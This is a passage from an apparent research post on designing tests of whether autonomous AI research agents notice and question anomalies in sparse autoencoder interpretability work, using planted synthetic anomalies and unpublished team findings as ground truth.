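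A second option is to plant an anomaly in a synthetic network or dataset. *SynthSAEBench* provides activations with known features, and SAEs trained on them show several faults that also appear in SAEs trained on language models. The benchmark revealed a new fault too, in which Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit noise created by superposition. But all the features in the benchmark are directions, so testing whether an agent would question that unit would require another kind of feature, perhaps one whose meaning changes with its strength.

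Researchers could ask some agents to improve reconstruction and others to explain the data, without mentioning the anomaly to either group. They could record separately whether each agent reported the anomaly, treated it as evidence against directions as the basic unit, and proposed a better one. They could ask a third group about the anomaly directly, as in BlindToChange, to check whether agents can find it at all. Testing agents on data with no anomaly would show how often they raise false alarms. In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one reader suggested having a second agent search for synthetic data that breaks the first agent's methods. That would help find faults, but the second agent would already know to look for them.

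Designers can only plant anomalies that they can imagine. The third option avoids this limit by using anomalies that nobody has explained, such as the part of the reconstruction error that a linear map can't predict. Because no answer exists yet, an agent can't remember it, but graders can't check the agent's work against it either. Kirgis and colleagues got around this problem by using graders who had already worked on the question but had not yet published. Interpretability teams sometimes have unpublished findings that would serve the same purpose. Anthropic's researchers, for example, had seen their dictionaries fail on handwritten digits before they published their main results on language models. Before announcing such a finding, a team could give an agent the same networks and compare what the agent noticed with the team's own notes. The team would have to leave the finding out of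 the instructions, whereas Kirgis and colleagues told their agents which question to answer.
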